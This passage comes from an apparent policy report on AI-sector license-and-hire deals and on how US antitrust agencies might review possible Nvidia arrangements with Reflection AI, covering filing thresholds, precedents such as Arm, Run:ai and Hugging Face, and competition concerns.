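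A later version, Kim's *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (2024), found a smaller gap when the founders stayed, the workers had been at the startup longer, or the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit.

Other studies cited by Bar-Isaac and colleagues give different figures. In one based on LinkedIn profiles, acquired workers stayed for 1.75 years on average, while similar direct hires stayed for 3.1. In another, which covered 98 technology acqui-hires from 2009 to 2013, 90% of the workers stayed more than a year. That sample came from press releases and internet searches, so it may leave out some deals that went badly.

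Kim's *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (2020) found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which a startup's employees founded new companies. Those companies could eventually replace some of the lost competition, although they might take years to become serious competitors.

### Incentives to join and fund startups

People often join a startup for less pay than at an established company, in return for shares that could become valuable. Investors accept many failures because one large success can cover the losses. If founders can leave with a few colleagues and a large pay package, employees and investors have to consider that they may not receive the gains they hoped for. Fridman quotes a venture capitalist who said that people now have to work out whether they are on Noah's Ark or the Titanic.

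Advisor Perspectives (2025) used Scale AI to illustrate the cost to investors. A fund that would have earned four times its money from a $29 billion sale might earn only twice from Meta's $14.3 billion investment. The comparison leaves out the 51% of Scale that Meta did not buy, though Scale's loss of customers presumably reduced that stake's value.

Investors' returns have varied widely. Investors in Prompt AI, whose staff Apple reportedly hired in October 2025, did not fully recover their money, according to a press report cited in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025). Founder Collective's *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires* says that early investors have often done very well, while late investors have had safer but more modest returns.

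The investment firm also roughly estimates that recent AI deals involved more than $5 billion in license fees, with about 300 employees hired and about 150 left behind. The last figure is probably too low, since about 120 people stayed at Covariant and Google left about 250 behind at Windsurf.

#### Why founders and investors agree to these deals

Broughman and colleagues argue that founders and investors turned to new deal structures because regulators had made ordinary sales riskier. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) reports that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft each bought between 9 and 39 companies in 2014 and no more than five in 2024. Stricter enforcement is one possible cause of the fall, but these counts do not show how much of it enforcement explains.

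A stock market listing is an imperfect substitute for a sale. A large company may pay more than public investors because it can combine the startup with its own business, or because it wants to eliminate a competitor. The market for new listings also rises and falls sharply. Rather than list, startups have stayed private for longer and let employees sell shares to outside investors. A license-and-hire deal is another way to pay investors without a sale or a listing, and it spares the founders constant fundraising.

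The paper uses a simple model to show what investors lose when a startup can no longer be sold. Suppose a listing and a sale would each bring in between $500 million and $1.5 billion, with every price equally likely, and staying private is worth $500 million. A startup that can choose the best of the three is worth about $1.17 billion on average. Without the option of a sale, the average falls to $1 billion. If staying private is worth $1 billion, the loss is about half as large because the startup has a better alternative.

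This probably overstates the loss because the model treats the two prices as independent. A strong stock market tends to raise both, so the best available price would often be similar without a sale.

A blocked sale can even turn out well for investors, though few startups could expect to do as well as the design software company Figma. Adobe abandoned its $20 billion purchase of Figma in 2023 under pressure from regulators. Figma listed its shares in 2025, and its market value was $67.7 billion at the end of the first day.

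There is little sign so far that these changes have severely reduced startup funding. American venture capital investment was lower in 2023 and 2024 than in the two boom years before, but still near its historical highs. Broughman and colleagues think it is too early to draw strong conclusions. They also cite a study of China's crackdown on large internet platforms, which found that startup investment and the number of new startups fell substantially in the affected industries. The crackdown went well beyond merger review, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a filing requirement.

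License-and-hire deals are worse for investors and many employees than a full sale at a high price, but better than closing down. Allowing the deals therefore encourages people to fund and join startups if the realistic alternative is failure, but may discourage them if the alternative is a much larger sale. The Federation of American Scientists worries about the second case, because venture funds depend on a few enormous successes.

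The deals may also change the kinds of startups people create. American Action Forum cites a description of companies that hire from top AI programs, publish research and wait for a larger company to notice their staff. This may help large companies find talented people, but it does little for product competition if such startups never intend to sell a product.

Researchers could measure these effects by comparing funding and recruitment at startups that are likely targets with those at similar startups that are not. They could also check whether employees have begun to demand more cash or better protection for their shares.

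### The efficiency defense

The best argument for license-and-hire deals is that a small team may have excellent ideas but too little money for the computing needed to train a large model. Joining a large company gives the team processors, data and a way to reach millions of users, so more people may benefit, and sooner. Caminade and colleagues give the example of Android, which began at a startup that had fewer than ten employees and was close to shutting down before Google bought it. They also note that the CMA doubted whether Inflection could raise the money it needed to keep developing its model.

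Employees who move in these deals generally do so by choice, and an employer that wants them badly has to pay them well. American Action Forum argues that if workers can leave easily, harm to consumers is hard to show. The startup's investors get money they can put into new companies, and a non-exclusive license lets the remaining company keep operating.

This argument is persuasive for a startup that has run out of alternatives, but weaker for one that could raise money and stay independent. OpenAI and Anthropic got much of their early money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but remained separate companies and compete with their investors' own AI models. An investment can therefore supply computing power without breaking up the team. However, FTC staff warned in January 2025 that such partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers and could give the investors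 sensitive information.

The freedom to leave also has limits. Suleyman's Microsoft stock vests over ten years, so leaving early could be expensive even without a noncompete agreement. And employees who stay behind do not share the benefits of moving.

### Applying studies of ordinary acquisitions

The retention studies measure how long people stay, not whether prices rose or innovation slowed. A company could keep every engineer it hired without harming competition, and it could weaken a competitor even if most of those engineers left within a year.

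Kim's figures may also be a poor forecast for license-and-hire deals. Kim proposes that acquired workers left partly because they had not chosen their new employer. The people who move in a license-and-hire deal have accepted an offer, so they may behave more like ordinary hires. The founders usually move too, and Kim, who left founders out of his main sample, found that workers were more likely to stay when the founders stayed.

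The 98 acqui-hires from 2009 to 2013 were also much smaller than Nvidia's deal with Groq. They involved about six workers each, and most cost between $2.5 million and $7.5 million. Nvidia paid Groq more than two thousand times the top of that range. These studies also cannot show what happens to the remaining company's product and employees after a license-and-hire deal, because an ordinary acquisition leaves no such company.

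The well-known license-and-hire deals cannot supply the missing evidence. There are only about ten, and they drew attention because of their size, famous founders or bad outcomes. Character.AI stopped building its own models and Groq attracted new investors, but neither result shows what would have happened without a deal. An average of the well-known deals' outcomes would also be a poor guide to smaller deals that nobody reported.

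A better study would start with all the AI startups that were plausible targets in a given year, including those that stayed independent, were bought outright or failed. It would compare similar companies and track their products, staff, pay and later funding for several years. The FTC could collect much of this information in a Section 6(b) study, but the oldest of the large AI deals is less than three years old.

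## How would each reported option for Reflection AI be reviewed?

Nvidia and Reflection have not published terms for any of the four options reported in the press. This analysis of how US agencies would treat each option therefore relies on assumed terms, and a detail such as whether new shares carry voting rights could change the answer.

| Option | Would the companies have to file in the US? | What could change the answer | Likely length of review |
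|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | Yes | Almost nothing, at any plausible price | At least 30 days, and probably many months |
| License-and-hire deal | No, under the FTC staff's current position | An exclusive license, or a transfer of code, contracts or other assets | No wait before closing, but an investigation afterwards could take a year or more |
| Larger stake | Probably, if Nvidia buys a large number of voting shares | Non-voting shares, or an earlier filing that still covers the purchase | 30 days, or months after a second request |
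| Chips or computing power | No | Payment in voting shares | None |

### A full purchase

If Nvidia bought all of Reflection, both companies would almost certainly have to notify the FTC and the DOJ, because any plausible price would be far above the filing thresholds.

The DOJ would probably take the case because it is already investigating Nvidia. It might let the 30-day waiting period run out, given Reflection's small revenue and the administration's support for American open-weight models. A second request seems more likely, since the DOJ is already asking about several of Nvidia's other deals.

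Three of Nvidia's earlier deals show how long the process can take after the companies sign an agreement.

#### Arm

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm is a British company that licenses its processor designs to many chipmakers, including Nvidia's competitors. Nvidia promised to keep that open licensing model, but in December 2021 the FTC sued to block the deal. It alleged that Nvidia could use Arm to hold back competitors and learn their confidential plans. The UK and the EU had also opened in-depth investigations.

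The companies gave up in February 2022, about 17 months after announcing the deal, and SoftBank kept a $1.25 billion deposit.

#### Run:ai

Nvidia announced in April 2024 that it would buy Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software distributes work among AI chips. The reported price was $700 million. After Italy referred the deal, the European Commission accepted the case on 31 October and cleared it without conditions on 20 December. It found that customers would still have other software that worked with Nvidia's chips. Clearance came about eight months after the announcement and seven weeks after the Commission accepted the case.

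American interest in the deal continued after that clearance. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026), Reuters reported that the DOJ has also scrutinized Run:ai and SchedMD, a company that Nvidia bought in 2025. SchedMD's open-source software schedules work on supercomputers.

#### Hugging Face

Nvidia signed its agreement to buy Hugging Face on 2 September 2026 and announced it the next day. EconoTimes, citing Nvidia's securities filing, reports that about $11.9 billion of the $12.93 billion price is for stockholders. Up to about $1 billion is stock meant to keep employees who join Nvidia. Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

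On 28 October Reuters reported that the DOJ was asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. Officials want to know whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point ..." and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry.

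The next day, 方 (2026) wrote in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that the DOJ had not publicly challenged the deal or announced a second request. The agencies don't normally announce second requests, so the DOJ could have sent one without the public knowing. As of 5 December 2026, there was no known later news about the review.

#### What these deals suggest for Reflection

Like Run:ai, Reflection has little revenue, but its reported valuation of $25 billion is nearly twice the price of Hugging Face. A reasonable guess is that a purchase would take four to ten months if the DOJ examined it closely but did not challenge it. A lawsuit could extend that to well over a year, as with Arm.

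Regulators can also approve a deal on conditions that last for years, as China did when Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020. Chinese regulators have since preliminarily found that Nvidia broke those conditions by supplying degraded products to comply with American export controls, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Nvidia's annual report. Reflection has no known business in China that would give Chinese regulators a similar role.

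### A license-and-hire deal

Under the FTC staff's current position, Nvidia would probably not have to file if it hired Reflection's staff and took a non-exclusive license. The companies could then close the deal as soon as they signed the contracts.

Several terms could change that answer:

- **Exclusivity.** An exclusive license to Reflection's training methods, even for one use such as coding, would look much more like a purchase of assets.
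- **Ownership.** If Reflection transferred its unreleased models or internal software outright, Nvidia would be buying assets, and a filing could be necessary if they were worth more than $133.9 million.
- **Contracts.** Taking over Reflection's government agreements or its work with Shinsegae would help the DOJ argue that Nvidia had acquired a business.
- **Shares.** If Nvidia also raised its stake, it would have to apply the filing rules to the new shares separately.

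The number of people hired would not by itself trigger a filing, but it would matter a great deal in an investigation, especially if Laskin, Antonoglou and most of Beam's developers moved together.

Fridman's test of whether the large company takes over the startup's previous business would be hard to apply to this deal. Nvidia already develops open-weight models, so officials might struggle to distinguish a continuation of Reflection's work from the ordinary growth of Nemotron. A project that kept Beam's code and team would be the clearest sign of continuity.

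The DOJ could still investigate after closing, and its Groq investigation has gone on for almost a year without an announced result. According to Torys, Omar Assefi called acqui-hires a "red flag" while acting head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division.

#### What a paid license would add to Beam

The Apache 2.0 license already lets Nvidia use, modify and sell Beam without paying Reflection, and Reflection can't withdraw that permission from people who follow the terms. The license also covers any Reflection patents that the published work necessarily uses, but a user who sues for patent infringement over the work loses those patent rights. People who redistribute Beam have to include the license, keep the relevant notices and mark the files they changed. The license provides no warranty and no general right to use Reflection's trademarks.

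Nvidia could therefore adapt Beam for its own chips or use it in a new Nemotron model today. But the weights do not show how Reflection produced them. A paid license could cover:

- the training code, including the penalty that taught Beam to use fewer tokens;
- the practice tasks and the software for grading them;
- training data, if Reflection's agreements with its suppliers allow it to share them;
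- unreleased models and earlier versions of Beam;
- Asimov, Reflection's earlier coding agent.

Nvidia would also want Reflection to promise not to sue. That promise might be worth more to Nvidia than the code, because Nvidia would be hiring the people who wrote it.

Beam's public weights would help Nvidia because other companies can use Beam too, so Nvidia could not be its only effective user. But the more technology Reflection has given away, the harder it is to explain a multibillion-dollar payment as a fee for technology. Nvidia attributed only about 15% of the price it recorded for the Groq deal to existing technology, even though Groq had not published its chip designs.

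The DOJ could also argue that the license to the unpublished material was exclusive in practice if everyone who understood the training code worked at Nvidia. That argument would be weaker if Reflection kept enough engineers to continue training models, or had already licensed the same material to another company.

### A larger stake

Buying more shares can require a filing even if Nvidia's stake stays far below a majority. This depends mainly on whether the shares carry votes for directors, what Nvidia's total holding would be worth and whether Nvidia has filed before. Preferred shares in American startups usually carry such votes.

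The FTC's regulations set a series of thresholds for voting shares. In 2026 they are:

1. $133.9 million
2. $267.8 million
3. $1.339 billion
4. 25% of the company's voting shares, if they are worth more than $2.678 billion
5. 50% of the voting shares, if they are worth more than $133.9 million

A company that files and completes the purchase can generally keep buying shares for five years without filing again, as long as it does not reach the next threshold. Nvidia's existing $800 million investment counts toward the total, so it could make a new filing more likely. But if Nvidia filed for those shares and that filing still covers further purchases, it could avoid a new one. Whether Nvidia filed for them is not publicly known.

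Suppose that Nvidia spent the whole $800 million on voting shares in October 2025, when investors valued Reflection at $8 billion, and filed at the time. If those shares are still worth $800 million, Nvidia could add almost $539 million before reaching the $1.339 billion threshold. But at a valuation of $25 billion, the same shares would be worth about $2.5 billion. That is already past the threshold, so Nvidia would have to file before buying any more voting shares. (The rise in value does not itself require a filing.)

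The HSR Act exempts purchases made "solely for the purpose of investment" if the buyer ends up with no more than 10% of the voting shares. Nvidia's percentage is unknown. Its $800 million would buy 10% of a company worth $8 billion, but only about 3% of one worth $27.5 billion.

Nvidia would have trouble using this exemption even with a small stake. When the FTC adopted its rules in 1978, it said competing with a company while holding its stock, or nominating someone to its board, could be inconsistent with a purely passive purpose. Nvidia competes with Reflection through its Nemotron models, and Reuters reported that the Financial Times called Nvidia a "strategic investor".

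Nvidia would not need to file when buying non-voting shares or a right to acquire voting shares later, although it might have to file before using that right. Section 7 could still apply in both cases, since it covers stock with or without voting rights.

If Nvidia had to file, the DOJ might see little reason to extend the 30-day waiting period for a modest investment that gave Nvidia no new rights. A board seat, a veto over a sale to another company or access to confidential plans would raise more questions. A majority stake would probably get the same review as a full purchase, because Nvidia would control Reflection in both cases.

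Such investments are routine for Nvidia, which put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in its 2026 fiscal year, according to Game Industry Library. But the DOJ's wider investigation already covers Nvidia's stakes in other companies, Stan notes, so officials might look at Nvidia's pattern of investments as well as this one.

A larger stake could also come before a purchase. Nvidia invested in Hugging Face in 2023, three years before agreeing to buy it. The Financial Times reported that Hugging Face turned down another $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 because the deal would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder and the founders wanted to stay independent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not confirm the offer when reporters asked, according to *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026).

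### A supply of chips or computing power

An ordinary sale of chips to Reflection would not need a filing, because the HSR Act exempts goods that companies buy in the ordinary course of business. Renting computing power is a service contract, so Reflection would not normally be acquiring assets.

The answer could change if Reflection paid for the chips with shares. The value of the chips would then count as the price of the shares, and the rules on voting stock would apply. A package of new shares and discounted chips could therefore require a filing even if the deal involved little cash.

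Antitrust law would still apply to a supply contract that needed no filing. Section 3 of the Clayton Act prohibits a seller of goods from requiring customers not to buy from its competitors if that may substantially lessen competition. If Reflection promised to train only on Nvidia's chips, the contract would raise that issue, although losing access to one small customer would probably not be enough to harm AMD or Google.

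The DOJ is already asking whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, 鲍's summary of Reuters' reporting. Favorable terms for Reflection would be a different practice, but they could interest the same investigators. As 鲍 points out, an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing.

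### Could Nvidia favor Reflection?

Reflection's main competitors are also Nvidia's customers. If Nvidia owned Reflection, it could give the company scarce chips first, lower prices or early access to new hardware. Nvidia could also learn about competitors' plans from the size and timing of their chip orders, which can indicate what kind of model they intend to train. The FTC raised a similar concern about confidential information in the Arm case.

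Nvidia would have little financial reason to mistreat its largest customers for Reflection's benefit. FutureSearch forecasts that Reflection will have $60 million in annualized revenue at the end of 2027. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia earned that much, on average, in a little over two hours. Losing even part of one large laboratory's orders would cost Nvidia far more than Reflection could plausibly bring in.

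That reasoning is weaker for small open-weight developers, which compete more closely with Reflection and have less bargaining power. Nvidia could delay their orders at little cost to itself. Its incentives may also change as large customers buy less from it. Forlini writes that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are developing their own chips, and that Nvidia sees open-weight models as an important source of future revenue.

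A purchase could also affect other chipmakers, because Reflection might then design its models to run best on Nvidia's hardware. That would make chips from AMD or Google less attractive to people who download the models. Reflection already trains on Nvidia's chips, so ownership might change little at first, but rival chipmakers would lose the chance that an independent Reflection would later support their chips equally well.

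This concern would be greater if Nvidia also completed the Hugging Face purchase. Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, told Forlini that Hugging Face's Transformers software library acts as a gatekeeper for model releases and that Nvidia's ownership would create a reason to disfavor Nvidia's competitors. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) also asked whether Nvidia would steer developers toward its own products. If it bought both companies, Nvidia, the leading supplier of chips to run models, would also own a model developer and the best-known site for sharing models.

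In its announcement of the Hugging Face deal, Nvidia promised that developers would remain free to choose their models, cloud providers and chips. That promise would help the DOJ judge Nvidia's plans, but it does not cover Reflection. It is also voluntary, so Nvidia could change it more easily than it could change a court-approved settlement.

To test for favoritism, the DOJ could compare delivery dates and prices for similar customers before and after Nvidia's first investment in Reflection. It could also check who at Nvidia sees customers' plans and whether any of those people work with Reflection.

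### Could a deal remove a competitor?

Nvidia has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face. A purchase would put its Nemotron models and Beam under one owner. A license-and-hire deal could have much the same effect if Reflection stopped developing models afterwards.

How serious this is depends on what customers regard as alternatives. Reflection is a small new entrant among all AI developers, and Beam is not a leader even among open-weight models. But the banks and government agencies that avoid Chinese models have fewer choices, so losing an independent American developer could matter to them.

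Much would depend on how officials measured the market. Olson reports that open-weight models have at times made up most of the use on services that offer many models, but only a small part of use by businesses, which spend far more. Olson also reported in early October that other Western developers were preparing open-weight releases that month. If those models are good enough for banks and agencies, the loss of Reflection would matter less.

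Nvidia could not remove the current version of Beam from the market, since anyone who has the weights may keep using and sharing them. The possible loss is in future models, because Reflection might have developed better ones, published them on generous terms or pushed Nvidia to improve Nemotron. None of that is certain for a company that released its first model in October. But Section 7 concerns likely future effects, so the DOJ would not have to wait for Reflection to become a major competitor.

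Nvidia also has less reason than most buyers to shut down a competing model. It gives many of its models away and makes its money from chips, so a good free model from Reflection can increase demand for Nvidia's chips. The DOJ would have a stronger case if internal documents showed that Nvidia expected Reflection to work with another chipmaker, or feared that Reflection would compete with the complete AI systems Nvidia plans to sell to institutions.

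### Would Nvidia's backing strengthen an American rival to Chinese models?

There is a good argument that it would. Nvidia could easily cover Reflection's computing costs and give its engineers more chips and technical help. Chinese developers such as Moonshot have released open models that rival leading American ones on benchmarks at much lower cost, which has raised concern in Washington, according to Fortune (2026). With more funding, Reflection could offer a stronger option to customers who avoid those models.

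Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want Reflection to succeed. Olson writes that hedge funds and trading firms are already eager to build private AI systems from their closely guarded data. Each system would need chips, whether or not Nvidia charged for the model.

But Reflection may not need a new owner to get these benefits. The agencies' merger guidelines give weight to a benefit only if the companies could not achieve it without the merger, and Nvidia could supply money and chips through a minority investment. Ownership would offer more than an investment if Nvidia had to share confidential chip designs with Reflection, or if other investors would not fund Reflection's next model. Reflection could also argue that it would fail without the deal, though its reported fundraising makes that difficult to argue for now. It would also have to show that it had looked for a buyer that posed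 less risk to competition.

The review would also depend on what Nvidia planned to do with Reflection's team and its own. If it kept Reflection separate and funded it properly, customers could have both Nemotron and a better Beam. If it merged the teams, they might produce one model that competed better with China's best, but customers would have one fewer American developer to choose from, and the DOJ would have to weigh those two effects. None of the reports describes Nvidia's plans in enough detail to predict the result.

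Competition with China is not a legal defense under Section 7, though it may affect which cases officials choose to bring. The DOJ declined to discuss Hugging Face with Reuters but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI.
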